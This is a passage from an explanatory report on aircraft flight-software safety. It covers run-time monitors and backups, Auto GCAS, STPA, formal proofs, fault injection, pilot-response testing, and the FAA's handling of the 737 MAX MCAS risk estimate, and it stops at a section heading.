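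The computer scientist Lui Sha described this pattern in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. *GURU* traces its later use in aircraft flight control and, by 2024 and 2025, in spacecraft. The standards body ASTM International made it the basis of F3269, a standard for keeping complex aircraft functions within safe bounds.

Engineers can then concentrate their most rigorous checks on the monitor. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) assigns development assurance level B to the monitor, level C to the main flight software and level D to the software that coordinates the swarm. Under F3269 alone, a drone whose monitor intervenes would end its flight or circle, and the other drones would not receive the reason. The proposed design sends them the drone's health status so that the swarm can replan.

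A backup that keeps a vehicle safe may still be unable to complete its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on runtime assurance deals with immediate dangers such as collisions, and adds a check on whether a self-driving car can still reach its checkpoints with its remaining budget. If a backup can keep an airliner circling safely but can't land it, the pilot gains time but still has to land before the fuel runs out.

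### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues define a safe region, S, as a set of aircraft states (position, speed, attitude and so on). A state is in S if the backup, taking over from that state, would keep the aircraft within every limit and bring it to a stable condition such as level flight.

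Detecting the danger and switching also take time, and the faulty controller keeps flying until the switch is complete. If the aircraft is in state x and the total delay is D, the condition is

R(x, D) ⊆ S

R(x, D) is the set of all states the aircraft could reach within the delay, whatever the complex controller commands. The monitor must start switching while every state in this set is still inside the safe region.

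Suppose an aircraft is descending at 200 feet per second when a fault pushes its nose down so hard that everyone on board is weightless. Its rate of descent then grows by about 32 feet per second every second. The backup pulls 2 g, which reduces the rate of descent just as quickly.

| Delay before the backup acts | Height lost during the delay | Height lost in the recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
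| None | 0 ft | 620 ft | 620 ft |
| 0.5 s | 100 ft | 730 ft | 830 ft |
| 4 s | 1,060 ft | 1,680 ft | 2,740 ft |

A monitor with a half-second delay must start switching at least 830 feet above the lowest safe height. If its designer forgot the delay and set it to act 620 feet above that limit, the aircraft would go about 210 feet below the limit. The last row uses the four seconds that autopilot tests in cruise allow the pilot. Limiting the main controller's authority would reduce every total except the first, because the fault could do less during the delay.

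Switching early has a cost too, since the backup will sometimes take over from a controller that was about to correct itself. Singletary and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × main command + λ × backup command

Well inside the safe region, λ is close to 0 and the main controller is free to act. As the aircraft approaches the edge, λ rises smoothly to 1 and the backup takes over completely.

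They tested the method in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. A human pilot took the place of the complex controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system prevented both. It passed all 14 test scenarios. This is good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft against bad commands, but much weaker evidence about how it handles false sensor data, which could cause the monitor to misplace the edge of the safe region.

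### How much safety a monitor adds

Suppose that a complex controller goes dangerously wrong once in 100,000 hours, and that its monitor misses one dangerous fault in 10,000. If the two are independent, a fault gets past both once in a billion hours:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

This meets the target for a catastrophic failure condition, which testers could never demonstrate for the controller alone. But now suppose that 1% of the controller's faults have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a false reading that both of them use. With f for the rate of dangerous faults, s for the share with such a common cause and m for the share of the others that the monitor misses, the rate of undetected faults is

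f × [s + (1 − s) × m]

The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Faults with a shared cause | Undetected faults | One in the fleet every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 billion hours | 330 years |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500 million hours | 170 years |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million hours | 3.3 years |

If only 1% of faults share a cause with a monitor failure, the system becomes about 100 times less safe. Improving the monitor's logic would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every other fault would still miss one every 10 million hours. Giving the monitor its own sensors, processor and power supply would help more.

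Engineers can't directly measure what fraction of dangerous faults have a shared cause. If that fraction is 0.01%, they would have to observe 10,000 dangerous faults to expect even one example. At one dangerous fault per 100,000 hours, that would take a billion hours.

### A monitor that may be perfect

In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published an argument that lets engineers multiply two probabilities without assuming that the controller and monitor fail independently. Rushby gives an outline of it. A monitor that is merely reliable may miss exactly the cases that the controller gets wrong, because difficult cases tend to be difficult for both. A perfect monitor misses nothing, however difficult the case, so engineers can use the probability that the monitor is imperfect, as Rushby did for a single program:

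P(both fail) ≤ P(controller fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

Suppose the controller goes wrong once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect monitor fails every time the controller does, the combined rate is at most one failure in 100 million hours. Reaching one in a billion would require a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection, which is about what Rushby guessed for level A software in general. That chance seems plausible for a monitor, because it can be far simpler than a flight control program and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that it is correct.

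The argument has limits. The probability of imperfection is a judgement about one program that every aircraft in the fleet carries. If that judgement is wrong, the whole fleet has a defective monitor, however small the estimated average risk. Rushby also notes that engineers must justify treating their beliefs about the controller and the monitor separately, which would be hard to do if one team had written both from the same misunderstanding. Even perfect software can receive false data, so the monitor's sensors need a separate analysis.

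### Auto GCAS

The best evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014. It guards against the pilot's mistakes and incapacity, so it monitors the pilot's flying rather than a complex controller's. Its record is therefore evidence that a monitor and backup can safely take control, but not that they catch software faults.

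*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in a US Air Force magazine, describes a ground-collision avoidance system. The system predicts the aircraft's path from GPS position and altitude and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control.

A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. The student was less than four seconds from death when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. No alert could have helped, because nobody in the aircraft could respond.

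JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, a news report from December 2026, quotes the manufacturer as saying that the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a web page with text from about 2019, gives the same count, so the true number may be higher. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. This estimate comes from the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, and checking it would require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the saves.

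In tests, the Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate under the test conditions was below about one in 560 pull-ups. That would be poor for a system that every flight depended on, but it is excellent for one that acts only when the aircraft is about to crash.

Other air forces are adopting Auto GCAS. Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026 and planned to start installing the system in its fleet that summer, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). The Taiwanese air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have saved the pilot, because it is software that needs working computers to fly the recovery.

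### How the pilot overrides Auto GCAS

The engineers who developed Auto GCAS at first let the pilot override it at any time by moving the controls. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying they changed this because a slight movement in the wrong direction was enough to take the aircraft below its minimum height. In high-g recoveries, he said, an override lasting 0.3 seconds left the aircraft hundreds of feet lower.

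In the design that followed, the pilot cannot roll or yaw the aircraft during a recovery but can pull up harder, as far as the angle-of-attack limit. The pilot can cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, so a small, accidental movement does not cancel it.

Auto GCAS avoids much of the conflict between hard and soft limits because a pilot who sees that it is wrong can cancel it with one action, without knowing why it is wrong. The Lufthansa crew could not escape a false limit until they switched off the correct air data units, which took them almost an hour. An Auto GCAS pilot still has to recognise the mistake in time, which is hard close to the ground in cloud or at night.

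### False alarms

A monitor that intervenes when nothing is wrong may create a new danger, and even if it doesn't, pilots may stop trusting it. LeClair and colleagues report that private pilots often ignore or disable terrain warning systems that give too many unnecessary alerts. Auto GCAS therefore follows three priorities in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It waits until the last moment to intervene so that pilots can still fly low on purpose.

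For the light-aircraft version, LeClair and colleagues distinguish nuisance activations from erroneous ones. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but acts when it doesn't need to, usually too early. An erroneous activation results from an error, such as one in the terrain map or predicted path, and can steer a safe aircraft into danger. They propose at most one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours in cruise, or one per 10 hours for continuous flight close to mountains. For erroneous activations that create a risk of collision, the limit would be one per 100,000 hours en route and one per 10,000 near airports.

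LeClair and colleagues justify these fairly generous limits with a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. If 100 aircraft would have hit the ground, and the system saves 90 of them but causes two new crashes, the ratio is 12/100, or 0.12. Regulators already accept this reasoning for systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. LeClair and colleagues still want much stricter limits on crashes that the system causes than on crashes it fails to prevent. They cite the 737 MAX as proof that a safety system must do more than prevent accidents that would have happened without it.

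Nuisance activations have been the harder problem. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025), Hook, Urban and colleagues studied NASA's system for light aircraft in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and it protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. Using recorded position data from more than 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30% of them, especially around airports. The recordings covered a little over 3,000 hours, so roughly one flight would have been affected for every 75 minutes recorded. That rate is about eight times the most generous limit LeClair and colleagues propose.

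LeClair and colleagues found few nuisance activations when they flew a version of NASA's system for 61 hours. Errors in the recorded data may explain part of the difference, since Hook and colleagues traced at least one false activation to an error in the recorded height. But Hook and colleagues also used about 50 times as many flying hours, including routine events such as practice landings, so their result is probably closer to what private pilots would experience. They conclude that the system needs further tuning.

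In an airliner, the harm from a false alarm depends on which function the monitor switches off. Boeing could make the redesigned MCAS quick to disable itself because losing it for the rest of a flight does little harm. It is much more serious to lose all three primary flight control computers just after touchdown, as China Airlines flight 202 did, because the automatic brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers stop working.

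### Complexity and shared requirements

A monitor, a backup and a switch can contain faults of their own, though supporters of run-time assurance argue that these parts are simple. The backup is often simple. The VISTA's, for example, was a level turn through 180 degrees. The monitor is more complex because it has to predict the aircraft's path to act neither too early nor too late. LeClair and colleagues doubt that flight and simulator tests alone could establish how often Auto GCAS would fail, and they recommend large numbers of randomised simulations as well.

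A simpler monitor needs wider margins, so it causes more false alarms. Separate hardware also adds size, weight and power consumption. The drone-swarm design is meant only for drones heavier than 10 kilograms. Airliners have more room, but every extra unit needs maintenance and can fail.

The most difficult objection to monitors is that they may share a wrong requirement with the system they check. Boeing assumed pilots would completely trim back each MCAS movement. A monitor that only checked whether each movement stayed within 2.5 degrees would have allowed every MCAS movement on the accident flights.

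Rushby proposes that the monitor check the safety requirements for the whole aircraft instead of the detailed requirements for the software. For MCAS, the monitor would check whether the pilot could still hold the nose up with the control column. A monitor with that rule would have stopped the repeated nose-down movements even if nobody had foreseen the false sensor reading that caused them. Somebody would still have had to write the rule and judge correctly how much force a pilot can apply.

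The monitor also needs data that the fault has not corrupted. On Lufthansa flight 1829, a monitor that used the two frozen sensors to check for a stall would have allowed the descent. In steady flight, the angle of attack is roughly the difference between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going. A monitor could have estimated it from the aircraft's motion sensors, which have no outside vanes to freeze, and found that it no longer matched the 4.5 degrees the computers were using.

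## Which reviews and tests find faults before an aircraft enters service?

A monitor enforces only the rules engineers have written, so they still need ways to find missing rules before an aircraft flies. The checks in DO-178C mostly compare code with its requirements. Other practices examine the requirements themselves, the data the software might receive and assumptions about what pilots will do.

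### Looking for unsafe commands

In a fault tree, engineers start with a hazard and work backwards through the failures and errors that could cause it. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, focuses on commands instead. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed.

Suppose that engineers apply STPA to a function like MCAS, which trims the nose down when the angle of attack is too high.

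1. They name the hazard, which is that the nose drops further than the pilot can hold with the column.
2. They draw the control structure. A sensor sends the angle of attack to a computer, which commands the trim motor. The pilots can command the same motor, and they learn what it is doing from the trim wheel, the column and the displays.
3. They examine each command. What happens if the computer doesn't send it, sends it when it shouldn't, sends it too early or too late, or stops it at the wrong moment? One answer is that the computer trims nose-down when the true angle of attack is normal.
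4. They look for reasons. The sensor may be frozen or miscalibrated, or the reading may be old. The pilots may fail to stop the trim because nobody told them about the function, or because the same false reading has set off a stall warning.
5. They write requirements. The computer must not trim unless two sensors agree, and the total movement must stay within what the pilot can counteract with the column.

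This list is much easier to write after two crashes than before. But in step 3, the analysts identify the dangerous command without estimating how likely it is. Airbus had dismissed two false angle-of-attack readings on the A320 as extremely improbable. With STPA, its engineers would at least have had to work out how the computers would respond to those readings.

In *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (2016), Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues compared fault tree analysis with STPA for the FAA. They used a published specification for flight guidance software, which calculates the pitch and roll commands that an autopilot follows. Other analysts had already identified 23 basic events in a fault tree analysis. The STPA team made 70 recommendations for requirements, and Heimdahl and colleagues concluded that STPA had found three times as many safety issues.

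That ratio means little because events and recommendations are different things, and many of the recommendations repeat from one autopilot mode to the next. Leveson was also evaluating her own method, and the specification left out fault detection and recovery, so it probably lacked requirements for restarts and lost power.

Individual findings are more persuasive. The specification called for a lamp to show that the autopilot was on, but the lamp would light whenever the software received a command to engage the autopilot, even if the autopilot then failed to engage. The analysts, who had little experience of this kind of software, noticed that the autopilot sent no signal back.

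Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report a more realistic trial in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. Specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other bodies applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments, then compared their results with in-service problems they had not been told about beforehand. They found flaws that the original teams had missed. Most also believed that STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, although they already knew how the aircraft's accidents had happened.

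The trial relied mainly on surveys of the participants and did not cover a full certification project. Thomas is also a co-author of the STPA handbook. STPA takes time to learn, and a team usually needs a leader with years of experience. It gives no failure rate, so engineers still need other methods to show that hardware meets its targets. Manufacturers may also hesitate to show regulators the results, because a stronger method can raise new concerns and delay certification.

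### Predicting the crew's mistakes

Engineers can examine the crew's tasks in a similar way. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method in which human-factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers work together to break a task into steps and list what a qualified crew might leave out or do wrong. They rate how severe each error would be, look for ways to prevent it or limit its effects, and rate it again.

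One step in handling runaway trim on the 737 is to move the cut-out switches. A crew might do this while the aircraft is still badly out of trim, as on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and then be unable to turn the hand wheel. Without any protection, this could be catastrophic. A checklist note might make the mistake less likely, but a limit on how far the software can move the stabiliser would be better because it reduces the harm even when the crew makes it.

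This analysis can cover errors too rare to appear in a few simulator sessions. It also avoids the risk that setting up a test for a particular error will alert the pilot to it. But the team can list only the errors it can imagine, and GAMA accepts that manufacturers may still need simulator tests to check that the list is complete.

### What a proof covers

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that software has a certain property for every possible input. They need a model of the software, a precise statement of the property and a set of assumptions. They then prove that everything the model can do satisfies the property, as long as the assumptions hold.

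Model checking is much stronger than testing because it explores every state a model can reach. It could have covered every sequence of sensor failures and restarts, including the one that exposed the fault on Malaysia Airlines flight 124. But engineers would have had to specify that the computer must never use a failed accelerometer, and they would have had to include restarts in the model. If they had left restarts out, the proof would have succeeded without revealing the fault.

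Trying to prove a requirement can also show that it is badly written. Heimdahl and colleagues describe a project at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, where one requirement was that pressing the heading switch would select heading mode if it was not already on. Nobody had found this controversial, but the model checker found two exceptions. A more urgent event could arrive at the same moment and take priority, or the pilot could press the switch while that side's guidance computer was only on standby. The engineers rewrote the requirement to allow for both.

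A proof can also succeed without proving anything useful. Suppose the property is that the steering guidance comes on whenever the pilot selects a mode by hand. If a mistake in the model stops it from ever registering a selection by hand, the property is true only because such a selection never occurs in the model.

A proof also cannot supply a requirement that nobody wrote. Even if Boeing had proved that MCAS never exceeded its limit on a single movement, the proof would not have ruled out repeated movements. A model checker can show that software breaks a rule about total movement, but an engineer first has to see the need for that rule.

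Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault have used proofs in place of some tests of individual pieces of code. According to their published reports, they saved nothing the first time, because engineers had to write the properties and check the assumptions. The savings came when the code changed and engineers could rerun the proof instead of revising many tests.

Generating code automatically may also remove an informal check. The programmers who built the heading function by hand knew how such systems should behave, so they allowed for both exceptions even though the requirement mentioned neither. A tool that generates code from a model works without that knowledge, so Heimdahl and colleagues argue that engineers must check the model more carefully if they automate the later steps.

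### Feeding the software bad data

Fault injection is a more direct way to find out how software handles failures. Testers deliberately send it wrong data, or disable part of the system, and watch what it does. Several past incidents suggest what they should send:

| Type of bad data | Test | Flight with a similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible | Angle of attack jumps to 74.5 degrees | Ethiopian 302 |
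| Frozen | Two sensors stay at 4.5 degrees while the aircraft accelerates | Lufthansa 1829 |
| Intermittent | Two short spikes arrive 1.2 seconds apart | Qantas 72 |
| Restored by a restart | A failed accelerometer returns to use | Malaysia 124 |
| Out of step | Two channels read moving pedals at different moments | China Airlines 202 |

Stale data are harder to detect than implausible data, because a speed reading several seconds old may look normal. In the flight guidance specification, the STPA team found no clear rules for when data become too old to use or what to do with half a message. They recommended time stamps on some data and an expiry time for all data. Without such a rule, testers can't decide whether the software has passed a stale-data test, so planning the test can expose a missing requirement.

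With fault injection, testers don't have to run very long tests waiting for rare failures. The fault on Qantas 72 occurred only if a second spike was under way at the moment the computer's 1.2-second hold ended. If a test sent one 0.2-second spike and then another at a random moment in the next minute, the second would have about a 1 in 300 chance of meeting that condition. Running 900 such tests would take 15 hours and give testers a 95% chance of triggering the fault.

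These figures are illustrative, but they show that the fault was not hard to trigger once somebody thought of repeated spikes.

Testers can use random combinations to reach cases they have not thought of, and this may work better than aiming for code coverage. In most of the systems that Heimdahl's group studied, tests that a tool generated to meet coverage targets found fewer faults than the same number of random tests. Random testing still requires a realistic range of failures and a definition of a dangerous response. The results also depend on how often testers inject each failure, so they don't give a failure rate for normal flying.

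### Testing pilots who don't know what is coming

A simulator test can show whether pilots respond as the safety assessment assumes. For a fair result, the manufacturer should test ordinary airline pilots without warning them of the failure, include every alert it would cause, and count the slowest responses as well as the average.

Test pilots are a poor substitute for less experienced pilots because experts diagnose problems differently. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) conclude that no method can reliably predict how pilots will behave in actual operations. They regard simulator performance as a best case, yet simulator studies from the early 1980s suggested allowing pilots 8 to 11 seconds to respond to an alert that requires immediate action. That is at least twice the four seconds that manufacturers have assumed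 for some failures.

The alerts that accompany a fault matter because they compete for the pilot's attention. Boeing left them out of its MCAS simulations because, it told the NTSB, it was testing pilots' response to uncommanded trim, whatever the cause.

Testing how crews respond to a surprise failure is expensive because each crew can provide only one unprepared response. After meeting a failure in the simulator, they will be less surprised the next time. Researchers also need to place the failure in an otherwise routine flight, or the pilots will guess that something is about to happen.

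An average can hide the most dangerous result. In the earlier example of runaway trim, the stabiliser moved 0.25 degrees per second and the pilot lost control after 5 degrees. Suppose nine of ten crews stop it after 4 seconds and the other takes 25 seconds. The average is 6.1 seconds, and the stabiliser moves only about 1.5 degrees in that time. In 25 seconds it moves 6.25 degrees, so the slowest crew would have lost control and crashed.

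In its 2023 report on the 737 MAX, GAMA proposed that manufacturers record every assumption about crew behaviour, test it and trace its effect on the design. Under the proposal, they would measure recognition and reaction together, and test the response both in isolation and in combination with other cockpit systems, including unchanged ones. They would test more when a task is more critical or an assumption is less certain.

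GAMA's later paper, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), gives non-mandatory advice on choosing the pilots. Airline pilots are generally the closest match to the people who will fly the aircraft. The selection should also consider language, culture, body size, training and flying experience. GAMA wants such pilots involved during development, when the design is still cheap to change, but admits that finding a representative group is difficult and costly.

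Views differ on how varied the group of pilots should be. A 2020 US law requires manufacturers to use pilots of different experience levels, including some from foreign airlines, in operational evaluations. Several FAA staff told Cardosi and colleagues that foreign pilots would make results harder to interpret, since the FAA does not control their training and some may be reluctant to admit difficulties. Research has also found that crews who had trouble with technical terms in English responded more slowly to malfunctions.

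That concern is reasonable when comparing the training needed for two aircraft, but it is a weak reason to exclude these pilots from a test of response time. Airliners are sold worldwide, and the safety assessment should allow for crews who may take longer to understand an English checklist.

Cardosi and colleagues report that the FAA's operational evaluations also involve few crews, usually only two or three besides the FAA's own pilots. If one crew in five would fail to control a fault, three crews chosen at random would still all succeed about half the time. Even when every crew succeeds, a test this small can't confirm an assumption about pilots, though a failure can show that the assumption is wrong.

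### What has the FAA done since 2019?

The FAA has gone furthest on the 737 MAX itself, refusing to let the 2020 redesign depend on the crew responding quickly to a stabiliser failure. Progress on general methods has been slower. The NTSB had asked for reliable ways to test assumptions about pilots, and then for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. In February 2024, Cardosi and colleagues reported that the FAA was still compiling and reviewing data on pilot performance. The voluntary guidance it issued that August does not set out a standard test. GAMA's papers fill only part of this gap because manufacturers can ignore them.

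The NTSB also wanted all airliners to have systems that diagnose failures and show pilots what is most urgent. The FAA has required better alerts on the latest version of the MAX, but this changes just one aircraft type. It is less clear how far manufacturers have reconsidered their assumptions about pilots for other aircraft already in service.

### The disclosure law and the 737 MAX 7

The same US law of 2020, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, also tries to ensure that the FAA knows about functions like MCAS. FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed in March 2026, quotes what manufacturers of large airliners must disclose:

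- the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that changes the flight path or speed, or operates a safety-critical control function, without a command from the crew
- the same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, including how they show their modes
- any failure or operating condition expected to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any poor handling quality that meets the rules only with the help of software
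- safety assessments for these automatic systems and for others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

MCAS moved the stabiliser without a command from the crew, so Boeing would have had to disclose it and submit its safety assessment, even though Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as only major. Manufacturers must also report changes that would materially alter what they have submitted, and Boeing's decision to raise the MCAS limit would almost certainly have qualified. The FAA's flight-control specialists might then have learned about the change, which they may have missed in 2016.

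The law covers new and amended type certificates, which approve an aircraft's design, but not supplemental certificates, which approve later modifications. The FAA has had an interim policy since November 2023 and was still writing permanent regulations in March 2026. Under this policy, manufacturers should identify the information in their certification plans and update it at agreed milestones.

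Disclosing a function does not ensure that anyone recognises its danger. If the FAA had received Boeing's assessment and accepted its assumptions about pilots, the law would have made no difference.

In August 2026, the FAA certified the 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of the 737 MAX. FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors, crew alerts and other new or critical areas. It required changes to the flight-control software and alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system to stop the engine inlet from overheating.

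This sounds like much closer scrutiny than MCAS originally received, but "performed or directly reviewed" could mean anything from running a test to reading Boeing's account of one. The FAA's statement does not give the response times that the assessments assumed or describe how pilots performed in tests, so outsiders can't judge whether this scrutiny solved the problem that the NTSB identified in 2019.

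### Standards or an explicit safety case?

Regulators have two main ways of deciding whether the evidence from all these practices is enough. Under a standard such as DO-178C, the manufacturer shows that it has met a list of objectives. In a safety case, the manufacturer writes down its claims about safety, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two.

Rushby sees advantages in both. Standards draw on decades of experience and set a minimum for every manufacturer. They work well in aviation partly because airliners resemble one another and change slowly. But a general standard may require too much work in one area and too little in another. It also doesn't require anyone to explain why the evidence shows that a particular aircraft is safe, so a gap can go unnoticed.

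It can also be hard to replace an old method with a better one. MC/DC, for example, encourages thorough testing, forces engineers to write detailed requirements and helps them find code that no requirement calls for. A manufacturer that used a proof instead might match the thoroughness of the testing but lose the other two benefits. Rushby therefore wants standards to state the purpose of each objective, and ideally the whole argument for safety.

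A manufacturer can fit a safety case to a new design and avoid unnecessary work. But a poorly argued safety case may look convincing, especially if few people have the skill to challenge it. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

An explicit safety case for MCAS would have required Boeing to justify the claim that crews would stop unwanted trim in time. A sceptical reviewer could have asked why the simulations left out the false sensor reading and the alerts it would cause. But Boeing had already stated its main assumptions about pilots, and the FAA had accepted them. Writing an assumption down helps only if an independent reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to reject it.

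It is probably best to keep the standards as a minimum and require an explicit argument wherever a design is new or depends on the pilot. Replacing the standards would give up a method with a good record for one that relies even more on expert reviewers. A manufacturer that wants a less severe rating for a failure because pilots will intervene should have to show the regulator how many airline crews faced the failure without advance notice, which alerts they received and what happened to the crews that were slowest to respond.

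## What is done when a fault is found in aircraft already flying?

When a fault is found in service, someone must decide whether the aircraft may keep flying while engineers correct it. New flight software can take months or years to write, test and approve. If the aircraft keep flying in the meantime, the pilot is often the main protection against the fault.

### How faults come to light

Crews report odd behaviour to their airline, the airline tells the manufacturer, and either may tell the authority. Information can get lost at each step. The captain of Lion Air flight 043 did not report the runaway trim, and Qantas technicians found nothing wrong with the unit that later upset flight 72.

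Flight recorders capture data whether or not a pilot notices or reports a problem. Six days after Lion Air flight 610 crashed, Indonesian investigators gave the FAA a first analysis of its flight recorder, which showed false angle-of-attack data and unusual stabiliser movement on that flight and the aircraft's previous one.

FAA engineers screen incoming reports for possible hazards, estimate the risk, look for causes and choose a response. They may skip steps in an urgent case. For airliners, they calculate the risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The US National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that no explicit agreement required airlines and manufacturers to supply the data TARAM needs, so analysts could not count on getting it in time.

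### What an authority can do

| Action | Binding? | Example | Protection until the fault is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish information | No | 737 MAX vertical navigation, 2026 | Pilots |
| Order a procedure | Yes | 737 MAX after Lion Air 610, 2018 | Pilots |
| Order new software by a deadline | Yes | A330 flight control computers, 2025 | Pilots and the existing design |
| Order a software change before the next flight | Yes | A320 elevator and aileron computers, 2025 | Aircraft carries no passengers |
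| Ground the fleet | Yes | 737 MAX, March 2019 | Aircraft does not fly |

The first two actions rely directly on the pilot. An ordered procedure is legally binding, but a crew may still not recognise the fault in time. When a software update has a deadline, pilots still have to cope with the fault until their own aircraft is updated, which could take a year on the A330.

Authorities can act fastest when an older version of the software is safe to use. Airlines could reinstall the previous version on the A320 in about three hours. In 2018 the 737 MAX had no earlier version of MCAS to return to, and without MCAS it would not have met the rules on how heavy the control column must feel.

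### The order after Lion Air 610

On 5 November 2018, a week after the crash, the FAA made a preliminary risk assessment and decided it had to act urgently. On 7 November it issued an emergency airworthiness directive that required crews to use a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure. The FAA meant this as an interim measure and told Boeing to change the software.

The FAA based its confidence in the procedure partly on flight 043. That crew had used the cut-out switches and landed, so the FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem. This was weak evidence, because the next crew had failed, and the crew of flight 043 had a third pilot in the cockpit and still needed almost four minutes.

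On 3 December, after the directive took effect, FAA staff completed a numerical estimate of the risk. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the staff assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation. They estimated that even with the new procedure, an uncorrected MCAS would cause more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the roughly 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. An FAA review board considered the estimate on 11 December. The FAA expected Boeing to have a correction by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

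Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after satellite tracking data and wreckage suggested a link to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018.

### What the estimate implied

In simplified form, the calculation is

expected crashes = expected failures × P(crash if the failure happens)

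The 15 crashes are an estimated total for decades of flying by a fleet that Boeing had mostly not built yet. The committee describes the estimate as one crash every two years, but the FAA was deciding whether a few hundred aircraft could fly for another eight months. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At Boeing's delivery rate, the aircraft in service would have flown about 240 aircraft-years between the directive and July 2019, so the chance of a crash in that time was about 2.5%.

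This figure depends heavily on the share of crews assumed to fail. The table changes only that share and keeps the FAA's other assumptions.

| Crews that fail to respond | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100 (FAA) | 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 71% |

The estimate may have been too pessimistic about the sensors. If one crew in 100 fails, 15 crashes require at least 1,500 false activations. At 3,000 flight hours a year per aircraft, that is about one every 290,000 hours. Boeing's records for the 737 suggested a comparable sensor failure about once in 10 million hours, or about 40 failures over the fleet's life. If half of those 40 crews failed, there would be about 20 crashes. Since such different assumptions lead to similar totals, the total alone is not enough to determine which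 set is right.

The MAX was not acceptably safe even by the FAA's figures. Fifteen crashes in that much flying is about one per 29 million hours, roughly 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The argument for letting the MAX fly was that it would carry this risk only briefly. This kind of argument is reasonable, and authorities could hardly manage without it, but here it depended on a guess about pilots.

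### Where the one in 100 came from

AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. The House committee considered this far too optimistic. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic.

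Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff in December 2019 that he had not known about that test and was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate. When asked about relying on pilots to prevent a catastrophe, he said that cockpit design treats the crew as one component among others and relies on them for some tasks.

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, described estimating such a number for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly to a particular failure, and their answers varied hugely. He settled on 1 in 100, based on his 35 years' experience with flight controls. He says in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* that the method "takes something that’s really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

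After Lion Air 610, FAA staff assumed that pilots would fail one time in 100, even though crews now had written instructions. That rate is also hard to reconcile with certification, where the safety analysis may assume that the pilot always succeeds. In the earlier example of runaway trim, the milder rating could tolerate only one failure in 10,000.

### The National Academies' review

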